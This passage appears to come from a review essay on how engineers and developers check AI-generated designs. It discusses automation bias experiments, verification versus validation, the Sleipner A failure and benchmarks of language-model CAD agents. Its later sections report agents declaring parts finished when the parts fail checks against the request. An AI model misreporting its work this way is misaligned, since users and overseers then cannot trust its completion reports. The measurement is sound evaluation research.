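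The clearest case of deference comes from the follow-up sessions, in which an experienced peer guided each newcomer. The undergraduate who couldn't see a bolt fitting in his bracket called it "goofy-looking" and said he would never design it that way. He had noticed a fault he could have corrected, but he accepted the design, saying "this is what it gave me, so I don't have a problem with that". Gmeiner and colleagues found that designers were sometimes unsure whether they or the AI were responsible for fixing a problem, and that some accepted imperfect results and blamed the system. A designer using SimuLearn, the bottle-holder tool, likewise settled for an imperfect result because she felt the software had more control than she did.

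### Working back from the shape to the input

An odd shape is more useful when the user treats it as evidence about the setup. A blocky part suggests that a load was duplicated, for example by applying the full force to every bolt hole, and a spindly part suggests that a support has cancelled a load.

One of Saadi and Yang's interviewees reasoned this way when adding loads to a thin feature so that the part would not be "just a twig". The interviewee who lowered some numbers after getting a solid block was guessing. The master's student in the 2025 study noticed the missing material between the bolt rings, which was a symptom of the wrong supports, but attributed it to the software.

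An engineer who knows roughly what the part should weigh can use its mass to narrow the diagnosis. As in the tripled-load example, the cross-sectional area of a solid member grows in proportion to the force F in tension, but only to F^(2/3) in bending. The table applies these rules to some common mistakes, assuming that the solver minimises mass and that strength alone determines the amount of material.

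| Mistake | Entered load ÷ real load | Mass ÷ expected mass, tension | Mass ÷ expected mass, bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full force on each of three holes | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Newtons entered as pounds of force | 4.45 | 4.45 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of force entered as newtons | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Kilograms entered as newtons | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

An engineer who expected 400 grams and gets 840 in a part that mostly bends should check whether the full load was applied to each of three holes. However, different errors can produce similar ratios. A part with 22% of its expected mass could come from a pound–newton mix-up in tension or a kilogram–newton mix-up in bending. Preserved geometry also makes the error harder to notice, because its mass doesn't change. If the preserved rings make up half the mass of the correct part, tripling the load in bending makes the whole part only about 1.5 times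 as heavy. The engineer can use the ratio to decide which entries to check first, but can confirm the cause only by checking them.

The method doesn't work when the user has set the mass in advance, and it can easily miss an omitted load case. No study appears to have tested how accurately engineers can infer a wrong input from a generated shape, so support for this skill comes from mechanics and a few designers' accounts.

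### Experiments on accepting wrong suggestions

The undergraduate's remark fits automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Most experiments on this bias involve tasks very different from mechanical design, but unlike the bracket studies, they measure how often people catch errors that researchers have planted.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment considered here. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value supposedly from an AI, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

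How often people caught an error depended on its type. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. All participants had received these rules in a tutorial, and they also appeared at the bottom of every screen.

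Participants caught 31% of the errors, while random guessing would have caught half, which suggests that the wrong values looked convincing. Lack of knowledge also led people to misjudge a suggestion that looked wrong but was technically correct. Only someone familiar with emissions accounting would know why it was correct, and just 21% of participants judged it properly.

Users can find a blocked bolt hole by looking carefully, as they can with the misread digits. A support that doesn't exist in reality is more like the rule-based errors, because the shape can look plausible to anyone who doesn't compare it with how the part is held.

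Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three conditions:

- Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, which meant that they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the regression analysis.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people judged the rest.
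- Half of the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. This didn't improve accuracy.

The result for required corrections is relevant to generative design, where rejecting a whole set of designs means finding the fault and waiting for another run. That takes far more time and effort than typing a number. If the effect carries over, people using slow solvers have a reason to accept the designs they already have.

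Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors and were less accurate. This part of the study was not randomised, and more than half of the participants hadn't completed the attitude survey. More seriously, no group read the tables without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors participants missed because they deferred to the AI and how many they missed because the task was difficult.

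*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI help. Over 420 participants answered questions from nine existing tests, which included factual questions, long texts and detecting deception. On the questions where the AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations.

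| Condition, on 122 questions with low AI confidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's two answers | 38.3% |

The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and much less by getting better at catching the AI's mistakes. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

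Average accuracy didn't fall, so the data don't show that bad suggestions made people worse. They are also too sparse to rule out a modest benefit. But the help had the least measurable effect when the tool was wrong, which is when an approver most needs to be useful.

### Shortcuts among developers who oversee coding agents

Software developers offer a closer comparison with engineers because they are professionals who review complex machine-produced work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents daily. The developers restricted beforehand what an agent could do, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result.

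Many developers found the final review difficult and looked for ways to make it manageable. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which discusses these interviews, reports that some treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

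These shortcuts are reasonable when time is short. Tests catch many errors, but only those somebody thought to test for. Similarly, a safety factor covers only the loads in the study.

Interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let faults through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Passi is an author of both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code. The survey recorded these developers' concerns but didn't count bugs.

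Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. People using generative design tools approve fewer things, each a whole part, so approval fatigue is probably a smaller problem for them than the difficulty of judging the part at all.

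### Experts, cadets and people who reject good help

Not every study finds that people defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI that helps people interpret data, and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the others tested crowd workers with no stake in the task, or experts on work they don't normally do. Three studies that combined experts with realistic tasks did find automation bias, but much less evidence of it.

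The review's breakdown of its nine studies adds up to ten, so the exact counts are unreliable. The studies also differed in many ways besides expertise, such as task difficulty and motivation. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers directly to professional engineers.

It is less clear which group a newcomer to generative design belongs in. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The bracket designers were in a similar position, because they knew mechanical parts but were new to specifying a part's loads and constraints for a solver.

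In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with relevant training at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

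In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as AI background and practice scores, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

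Training in the use of AI may explain the difference, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, close to guessing. Knowing the subject may therefore protect people as much as knowing about AI does. The researchers also surveyed the two groups three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

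Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-use a much bigger problem than over-use. That figure is probably far too high. They say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 of them. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, would produce only about 520 trials with any advice at all. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch.

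Better evidence of under-use comes from the 2023 study, where some SimuLearn users abandoned its optimisation features after one attempt, although the features might have saved them work. Others in the same study accepted a part they had reason to reject. Neither group could make sense of what the software had produced. A general warning to trust AI less would have helped the people who accepted the part, but it might have made those who abandoned the features worse off.

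### How far this applies to engineers

Errors in generative design often have a different source from those in the experiments. Beck and colleagues planted false values, and an attentive reader could find the right ones in the table. A solver's safety factor is often roughly correct for the loads and supports the user entered, and the error lies in those inputs. Someone who accepts the figure may therefore be trusting their own earlier work as much as the machine's. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a related effect, customisation bias, in which people over-trust a system because they believe its output reflects their own knowledge or input. Spending an hour on the setup could make an engineer less suspicious of the result.

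Kahn and colleagues asked for an answer before they offered any advice, but Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Users of generative design normally see the tool's shapes without having drawn one themselves, which may make it harder to disagree. On the other hand, engineers have professional training, can run further tests and may be liable for a failure, which may make them defer less. None of the percentages above can therefore be used to estimate how many bad parts engineers approve.

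Researchers could learn more from a direct experiment in which they give engineers a set of generated parts, some with planted faults such as a duplicated load or a blocked bolt, and record which ones the engineers reject. They could tell half of the engineers that a colleague had designed the parts. As of late 2026, no published experiment of this kind seems to exist. Such an experiment would need more people than the bracket studies had. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 70% of faults, researchers would need about 90 independent judgements in each group.

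Recent work on AI-generated CAD models mostly evaluates the models rather than the people who check them. *DrawScore* (2026) proposes scoring a model by comparing its engineering drawings with those of the correct part, because engineers typically inspect parts this way. Measures based on volume easily miss small features. A slot 2 millimetres wide, 2 deep and 20 long removes only 0.08% of the volume of a block measuring 100 by 50 by 20 millimetres, but its edges show up clearly in a drawing. Comparing drawings therefore seems a sensible way to inspect machined parts with flat faces and sharp edges. It would probably help less with the smooth, branching shapes that solvers produce, which have few edges to compare.

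Some faults don't appear in any single view of a design. A broken link between two dimensions, for example, may become visible only when someone changes one of them. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) finds recurring errors in how GPT-6 Astra links a CAD model's parameters and fits parts together, and concludes that professionals still need to verify the results. *OrthoLatentCAD* (2026), which describes a system that turns hand-made drawings into CAD programs, identifies the main risk of deploying it as users relying too much on output that looks plausible or compiles. It advises designers to verify the dimensions and inspect the steps that built the model before anyone manufactures the part.

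## Why a check that reuses the same inputs misses the error

An engineer who doubts a generated part will often run another stress analysis on it. If Fusion sets up that analysis from the generative study, any wrong load or support carries over, and the part will usually pass anyway.

### The argument and an example

If the tool works properly, the part it returns meets the requirements that the user entered. A check based on those same requirements will therefore tend to pass, even if they differ from the requirements that the part really has to meet. Only a check against the real requirements can show the engineer whether the part meets them.

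Passing a check against the entered requirements s guarantees that a part satisfies the real requirements r only if every part in A(s) is also in A(r). This holds when the entered requirements are at least as strict as the real ones, for example when the user overstates a single load.

Take the earlier mix-up of kilograms and newtons. A bracket has to carry 1,200 kilograms, or about 11,770 newtons, but the user enters 1,200 newtons, with a required safety factor n of 2. Let σ be the yield strength of the material, F_s the entered force, F_r the real force, and k the highest stress that one newton causes in the part. A solver that minimises mass removes material until k reaches its limit:

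k = σ/(nF_s)

A second analysis with the same load case then gives:

reported safety factor = σ/(kF_s) = n = 2

The real force doesn't appear in this calculation, so it can't affect the result. Under the real force, the safety factor is:

true safety factor = σ/(kF_r) = nF_s/F_r = 2 × 1,200/11,770 ≈ 0.2

The bracket therefore begins to yield at 2,400 newtons (the weight of roughly 245 kilograms), which is about a fifth of its real load. A linear analysis can't describe how the metal behaves beyond that point, but the engineer already knows enough to reject the part.

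A colleague who receives the finished file and runs it in another program, or with smaller elements, will also get about 2.

For illustration, suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the load case is right, and that 95% of parts pass the repeated analysis whether the load case is right or wrong. After a pass, the chance is still 50%. Suppose someone then works out the load again from the engine's documents, and that this check passes 95% of correct load cases but only 20% of wrong ones. A pass then raises the chance to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. In general, a pass is evidence that the load case is right only if a wrong one would have been less likely to pass.

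The total support reaction can still give the mistake away, but only to someone who knows that the bracket carries more than a tonne.

### Faults that a repeated analysis can find

Reusing the inputs is a sensible way to look for faults that arose after the user entered them.

| Fault | Likely result of another analysis with the same load case |
|---|---|
| Elements too large to capture a stress peak near a bolt | Smaller elements give a higher stress |
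| A programming error in the original solver | An independent program gives a different stress |
| A member that someone thinned by hand | The stress rises |
| A shape damaged during export | The stress, volume or mass changes |
| A wrong force, unit or support | The part passes again |
| A load case that nobody entered | The part passes again |
| A blocked bolt hole | The part can pass, because the analysis doesn't simulate assembly |

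For example, a solver working with large elements might report a safety factor of 2 and miss a peak where the stress is 35% higher. A finer analysis would reduce the factor to about 1.5. Similarly, if someone trims an arm from 10 to 8 millimetres deep and the bending moment stays the same, the stress rises by a factor of (10/8)² ≈ 1.56, so the safety factor falls from 2 to about 1.3.

These comparisons work even if the user entered the wrong force. In a linear analysis with one load, the trimmed arm has 56% more stress than the original at both 1,200 and 11,770 newtons. The engineer can therefore learn how much the edit weakened the part without learning whether either version is strong enough.

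### Verification and validation

Engineers call these two kinds of check verification and validation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Verification therefore tests whether the calculation was done correctly, while validation tests whether it describes the real part in use.

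*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, defines verification as comparing the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model. It defines validation as comparing the simulation with experimental measurements. The module lists external loading as input data, so an analysis can solve the equations almost exactly for a load that the part will never carry. It also warns that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently.

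Verification in NASA's sense can catch some input errors. One method NASA describes is to write every input to a log file and compare the log with the intended inputs. This would catch a typing error, such as 1,200 newtons instead of 12,000, but it wouldn't catch a user's mistaken belief that 1,200 was correct, because the log would match what the user intended.

To catch that mistake, someone has to trace the number to its source. NASA requires records of all input and output units and of each input's "pedigree", meaning its path from the original source to the form used in the model. The handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026), distinguishes five qualities of input data. The examples in the last column apply them to the engine bracket.

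| Quality | Meaning | Example for the load on the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Notional | An uninformed or hypothetical estimate | A placeholder of 1,000 kg |
| Informed | An estimate based on education or experience | An engineer's guess from similar engines |
| Specified | A value from the system requirements | The figure in the design brief |
| Derived | A calculation from known characteristics | The sum of the component masses, divided among the mounts |
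| Measured | A reading or calculation from the actual system | The force on each mount, measured with a load cell |

If the record gives the source of the load as "1,200 kg, design brief", a reader can see that the study's 1,200 newtons is wrong. The standard requires teams to assess and report the quality of the inputs, but it leaves the project to decide what quality is good enough.

NASA also expects engineers to validate a model's concept before they compare its results with measurements. They have to show that they have stated the problem clearly and that the conceptual model addresses it. The handbook gives a free-body diagram as an example of a conceptual model, so an engineer could look for a missing force or an invented support before running the solver.

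Validation can repeat the original mistake. The standard accepts a comparison with a more detailed simulation as validation evidence if that simulation meets similar conditions. If both simulations use the same wrong load, they can agree closely even though neither applies to the real part. A physical test has the same weakness if the technician copies the test load from the study. The bracket in the example would easily hold 1,200 newtons in such a test. A better test is to increase the force until the bracket yields, at about 2,400 newtons, and compare that force with the weight it has to carry.

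Engineers also need to verify a model before they validate it. NASA's handbook warns that if they validate first, they may misidentify the cause of a mismatch. If a printed bracket breaks earlier than predicted, they can't tell whether the load case or the calculation was wrong until they have checked the calculation.

### A calculation error at Sleipner A

In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil and gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. Nobody was injured, but the loss was about $700 million, according to NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation. The case is a well-known example of engineers relying on an incorrect computed result.

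The base consisted of 24 concrete cells, each 12 metres in diameter, with four shafts. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports on the inquiry by Statoil, the Norwegian oil company. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements for the overall analysis. The inquiry found that errors in this analysis left the area around the tricells too weak for the forces it would face. It also found that the designers had detailed the steel reinforcement badly and hadn't designed the tricell joint separately.

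According to an account based on a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, the finite element model approximated the tricell inaccurately and underestimated the shear stresses by 47%. NAFEMS puts the error in the shear forces at about 45%. If the calculated force was 47% too low, the real force was nearly 1.9 times the figure the designers used (1/0.53).

The wall that failed had no stirrups, which are steel loops that help concrete resist shear. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* attributes their absence to the underestimate in the finite element analysis. It also calculates that the tricell could have withstood the pressure of about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain reinforcing bars had been about half a metre longer.

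Strong evidence supports this explanation. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation, and a full-scale trial with eight test sections confirmed the causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

Sleipner was mainly a failure of verification. The designers knew that water would press on the walls, but the model calculated the resulting forces badly. The inquiry didn't blame a wrong entry for the pressure itself, so a second analysis with the same pressure and a better representation of the tricell could have exposed the error. The bracket is different because its load was wrong, so even a perfect analysis using that load would report a safety factor of 2.

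The shared-input problem did exist one step later, when the reinforcement designers used the calculated shear forces as their inputs. Anyone who checked the steel against those forces could have approved it, because the forces were already wrong. An independent estimate of the forces would have been more useful. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the accident, points out that they can often predict where the critical sections will be, and in this case the size of the shear force too.

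The estimate can be very simple and needs no finite element model. Suppose, for illustration, that a wall spans 4 metres between two supports and 60 metres of water presses on one side. The pressure is about 590 kilonewtons per square metre. By symmetry, each support takes half the load, or 590 × 4/2 = 1,180 kilonewtons for every metre of wall height. An engineer who did this calculation and then saw 620 in the computer output would know to investigate.

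*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) similarly calls for more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching and better coordination between preliminary design and the overall finite element analysis.

### Brackets that passed with a wrong load case

In the 2025 bracket study by Gmeiner and colleagues, 11 of the 15 designers who had support submitted a bracket that passed the researchers' structural analysis, but only eight had set up the load case correctly.

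| Load case | Passed the structural analysis | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with support | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong, with support | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong, without support | 0 | 5 |

Nine of the 12 designers who entered a wrong load case had brackets that failed the analysis. Fusion had presumably shaped the brackets to suit the loads entered, so many of them would probably have passed a check that reused those loads. The study doesn't report what safety factors Fusion displayed, so it doesn't directly test whether such a check would miss the error.

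The other three brackets were strong enough despite the wrong setup. Two of them, by a doctoral student and a mechanical engineer, failed the mass criterion, probably because they were too heavy, since both were strong enough. This would happen if a designer applied the full load to each of three holes. A bracket with a calculated safety factor of 2 would then have a real factor of 6. The expert who helped two of the designers, including the mechanical engineer, described seeing "really hefty results like blocky stuff" and tracing them to that mistake.

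The third bracket, by a master's student, also met the mass criterion. The student had corrected a faulty load case, then changed it for the worse when a question from the support agent raised doubts about it. Gmeiner and colleagues don't explain why the bracket still passed, but the safety margin may have absorbed the error. If a user enters a load that is 30% too low and asks for a safety factor of 2, the true factor is still 1.4.

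Even when a part passes by luck, the error in its study can make a later part fail. If a colleague reused the study and lowered the required safety factor to 1.25 to save weight, the true factor would be about 0.88, and the new part would yield under its normal load. An independent analysis of the finished bracket would have shown that the original bracket was safe, but it would not have validated the study file.

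In this small sample, inspecting the load case would have flagged every bracket that failed the structural analysis and three that passed. An engineer can do this inspection before running the solver, which takes half an hour. The inspector needs an independent idea of what the load case should be, and ideally isn't the person who entered it.

Another doctoral student in the study had misread the weight the bracket was supposed to hold. The support agent pointed out that the entered load didn't match the brief, and the student corrected it. Repeating the stress analysis with the same load wouldn't have revealed the error. But the student's final load case was still wrong and the bracket failed, so comparing one number with the brief wasn't enough. The brief can also be incomplete, as it was about the bolts, and a reviewer who relies on it alone will miss whatever it leaves out.

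### Correctness and fitness in students' work

A similar distinction applies when software students review text and designs from a chatbot. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals in which 145 first-year students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported intervening 172 times, for example by editing the output or changing the prompt.

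The researchers sorted the reasons into correctness problems, such as factual or logical errors, and fitness problems, where an answer was plausible but unsuitable for the task. Such an answer might be too generic, incomplete or outside the project's scope. Fitness problems appeared in 74.4% of the interventions and correctness problems in 16.9%, with some interventions involving both. In 15.1%, the researchers couldn't identify a specific fault.

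This suggests that beginners can consider whether an output suits their purpose, not only whether it is correct, which is closer to validation than to verification. It doesn't show that they do this well. Students had to describe an intervention only if they rated the output as flawed, and they rated 82% of the outputs as perfect. Nobody independently checked those ratings, so the study can't show how many unsuitable outputs the students accepted. The course also focused on requirements and design rather than programming, which probably made problems with suitability more common.

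Students brought in documents or other outside evidence in only eight of the 172 interventions. In many of the others, they may have judged the output mainly against their own understanding of the project. If they had also based the prompt on that understanding, a requirement they had overlooked would probably be missing from both the prompt and the check.

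## Parts built by language models from written requests

A language-model agent can build a bracket from a one-sentence request, choose every dimension the request leaves out, and report that the part is finished. How often that report is wrong depends heavily on whether the agent had to look at the part's measurements before reporting.

### From a sentence to a solid

These agents usually write their scripts in Python. A library such as build123d supplies the modelling commands, and a geometric kernel called Open Cascade computes the solid. The kernel stores the part as exact faces, edges and corners, so it can also report the volume, the outer dimensions, and the radius and position of every hole.

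Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, describe a system that divides this work among several agents:

1. A planner turns the request into a list of components, target dimensions and constraints such as the number of holes.
2. A coder writes the script, with reference notes on the library's commands.
3. An ordinary program runs the script and measures the solid. If the script crashes, an agent reads the error message and corrects the code, up to three times.
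4. A stronger model compares the request with the code, the measurements and three rendered views. If it rejects the part, another agent revises the code, up to five times.

One test request describes a shaft coupling 60 millimetres long. It has a hub 28 millimetres in diameter, a 50-millimetre flange at each end, a 14-millimetre bore, a keyway, and six 6.5-millimetre bolt holes on a circle 38 millimetres across. The script extrudes three discs, joins them, and subtracts the bore, keyway and holes. If the script left out the bore, the outer dimensions would still be right, but the volume would be nearly a fifth too large.

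Few users would write such a complete request, and even this one leaves too little room for the bolt heads. The bolt axes are 19 millimetres from the centre and the hub takes up 14, which leaves 5. A standard M6 bolt head is about 11 millimetres across its corners and needs 5.5 to turn, so it would hit the hub. Barkley and colleagues score each part by comparing it with a reference part that follows the same description, so an agent could get full marks for a coupling that nobody can fasten with ordinary hexagonal bolts.

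### Dimensions that nobody gave

Unlike a form, a written request doesn't show the user which values are missing. A user who reads Python can find every dimension in the script that the model writes, but a hole radius that the user stated looks the same there as one that the model made up.

In one of several examples in *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a request described a cylindrical rod 200 units long but left out its radius. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was supposed to catch such gaps, marked the request as complete, so the model that wrote the code had to make up a radius. The intended radius was 19. A radius of 10 would have given the rod about a seventh of the intended bending strength, which is proportional to the cube of the radius.

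Another request, for an L-shaped block, omitted the block's thickness and one coordinate of a corner. Sonnet 4.5 asked about the corner but missed the thickness. A user who answers such a sensible question could easily assume that the agent has checked everything else.

### An L-bracket 40 or 48 millimetres deep

Sometimes a request includes every number and still fits two different parts. One task in the benchmark from *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) was an L-bracket with a 60 × 40 millimetre base and a wall 8 millimetres thick. The bracket is 40 millimetres deep overall if the wall stands on the base, but 48 millimetres deep if the wall goes behind a full-sized base.

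The difference could easily matter in use. The deeper bracket wouldn't fit in a 40-millimetre recess. The shallower bracket has only 32 millimetres of clear base in front of the wall, so a bolt hole 20 millimetres from the front edge would be 12 millimetres from the wall instead of 20, which might not leave enough room for the socket.

The automatic grader accepted only the 40-millimetre bracket. Rodrigues and colleagues defend this reading by arguing that engineers normally give the legs of an angle bracket as overall lengths, and that the request used the term "overall height" for the vertical leg. But one co-author, a practising mechanical engineer who had written neither the requests nor the grader, read the request the other way when he judged a sample of the parts without seeing the grader's results.

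The engineer and the grader disagreed on 14 of the 81 sampled parts, and 10 of those were L-brackets. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 overall and 0.87 without the L-brackets, against a target of at least 0.8. The grader counted 13 L-brackets as wrong parts that had been reported as finished, but the engineer passed nine of them.

Neither reader was careless. The request seemed complete to both, and the agents that built the deeper bracket may also have treated it as complete. Asking the agent to check its work against the request might not help, because it could interpret the request the same way again. The user could have prevented the problem by stating the overall depth, but only after realising that someone might read the sentence differently.

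### An agent that asks before it draws

ProCAD, Yuan and colleagues' system, tries to find such problems before its coding model writes any code. A clarifying model first reads the request and either accepts it as it stands or returns a list of questions. After the user answers, the clarifying model writes a complete description for the coding model.

ProCAD is instructed to look for vague sizes and for dimensions that contradict each other or can't form a solid, and to ask as few questions as possible. In one example, a request gave the radius of four holes as 8 in one place and 10 in another. ProCAD asked which was right. Sonnet 4.5 asked that too, but also asked the user to confirm four hole positions that the request had stated clearly.

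To train the clarifier, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, remove dimensions from complete descriptions or add contradictions to them. They kept only the changes that made the resulting part much worse, so the clarifier learned to ask about gaps that affect the shape. GPT-5-mini also simulated the user, answering the clarifier's questions based on the original description.

The table shows the results on this kind of test request. The shape error is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the generated surface lies from the correct one, so lower is better.

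| Who asks and who builds | Mean shape error | Median shape error | No valid part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds without asking | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 asks, ProCAD's coder builds | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD asks and builds | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

The two systems that ask questions have the same median, so they do about equally well on a typical request. ProCAD's advantage comes from producing fewer badly wrong parts.

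Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with people, who wrote 100 ambiguous requests and answered the clarifying questions. CAD experts then scored how well each system had resolved the ambiguities, on a scale from 0 to 1. ProCAD averaged 0.79 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.70. ProCAD had scored 0.93 with simulated users, though that test also included requests with nothing to resolve. The people had the complete description and a picture of the part, so they always knew the answers, which an engineer at the start of a project often doesn't.

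Almost all of ProCAD's failures came from asking too few questions. It resolved 98.2% of requests with one problem but only 77.1% of those with two. If it found each problem independently, the second figure would be about 96%, so finding one problem seems to make it more likely to overlook another. Everyday requests may omit five or six dimensions, so ProCAD may do even worse on them.

The number of questions mattered more than the number of rounds. In a separate comparison with Sonnet 4.5 as the clarifier, the mean shape error more than doubled when the model could ask only one question instead of asking them all at once. Requiring a follow-up nearly tripled the time but raised the share of resolved ambiguities only from 80% to 81%.

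ProCAD's training covered missing and conflicting numbers. The L-bracket request had neither, so ProCAD might not have asked about the wall. ProCAD also checks only whether the words determine a shape. It would pass the shaft coupling, whose dimensions are all present and consistent, even though the bolts don't fit.

### Wrong parts that agents reported as finished

Even a clear request can produce the wrong part, and the agent may not mention it. Rodrigues and colleagues call an attempt a silent failure if the code produces a valid solid and the agent states that it is done, but the solid fails at least one check against the request.

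The test consisted of 13 written requests, with their requirements turned into 122 automatic checks of dimensions, hole positions, volume and similar properties. Five requests were for parts with a single main feature, such as a washer. Six were for more complicated parts, such as a stepped shaft, and two required the agent to edit existing code. In each condition, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max each attempted every request three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

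In the first of three conditions, single-shot, the agent wrote the code once and never saw the result. In the measured condition, a program ran each version of the code and gave the agent the kernel's measurements, but not the target values or the grader's verdict. The agent could not declare the part done until it had seen the measurements of its latest code. In the third condition, the same model acted in turn as planner, coder and checker.

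| Result, out of 156 attempts | Single-shot | Measured | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed completion | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Claimed, and the part was correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed, but there was no valid solid | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Correct share of claims (claim precision) | 64% | 96% | 96% |

Part of the rise in claim precision concerns failures that a user would notice anyway, since 33 of the single-shot claims came with code that produced no valid solid. Without those, 22 of the remaining 120 claimed parts are wrong, or 18%, compared with 4% in the measured condition. If errors were independent, an assembly of ten parts would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong part at the 18% rate. At the 4% rate, the chance would be about 33%, which is still too high to skip inspection.

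The separate checker also prevented most silent failures, but it held back 11 correct parts, and 53 attempts never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's comments instead of the kernel's raw output.

The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 13 tasks, and the 95% interval for the single-shot rate runs from about 6% to 24%. The difference between the conditions is more certain, and it remains when the disputed L-bracket is excluded, with silent failures falling from 16 to 2 out of 144. Halving all the tolerances changed none of the verdicts, and quadrupling them removed only seven of the 22 single-shot failures, so most of the errors were large.

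### The rule about claiming completion

In the measured condition, the agents had measurements and also a rule that stopped them from claiming completion too early. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts with the same measurements but without the rule, so an agent could revise its code and declare the new version done without seeing what it had produced.

Silent failures rose from 5 to 14. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.056), so this result is marginal on its own. One of the four models, Qwen, moved in the opposite direction, with two silent failures with the rule and none without it. The effect on claim precision was much clearer. It fell from 96% to 68%, and the share of correct parts fell from 78% to 64%.

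The comparison is flawed because the researchers ran two of the models without the rule three months after running them with it, and used a different service for one of them. Still, the explanation is plausible, because an agent that changes one dimension to correct a hole may break something else, and the old measurements wouldn't show the damage. The rule also takes little computation to adopt. The measured agents read about 13 times as much text per attempt as the single-shot agents, but that was still only a few thousand tokens (word fragments).

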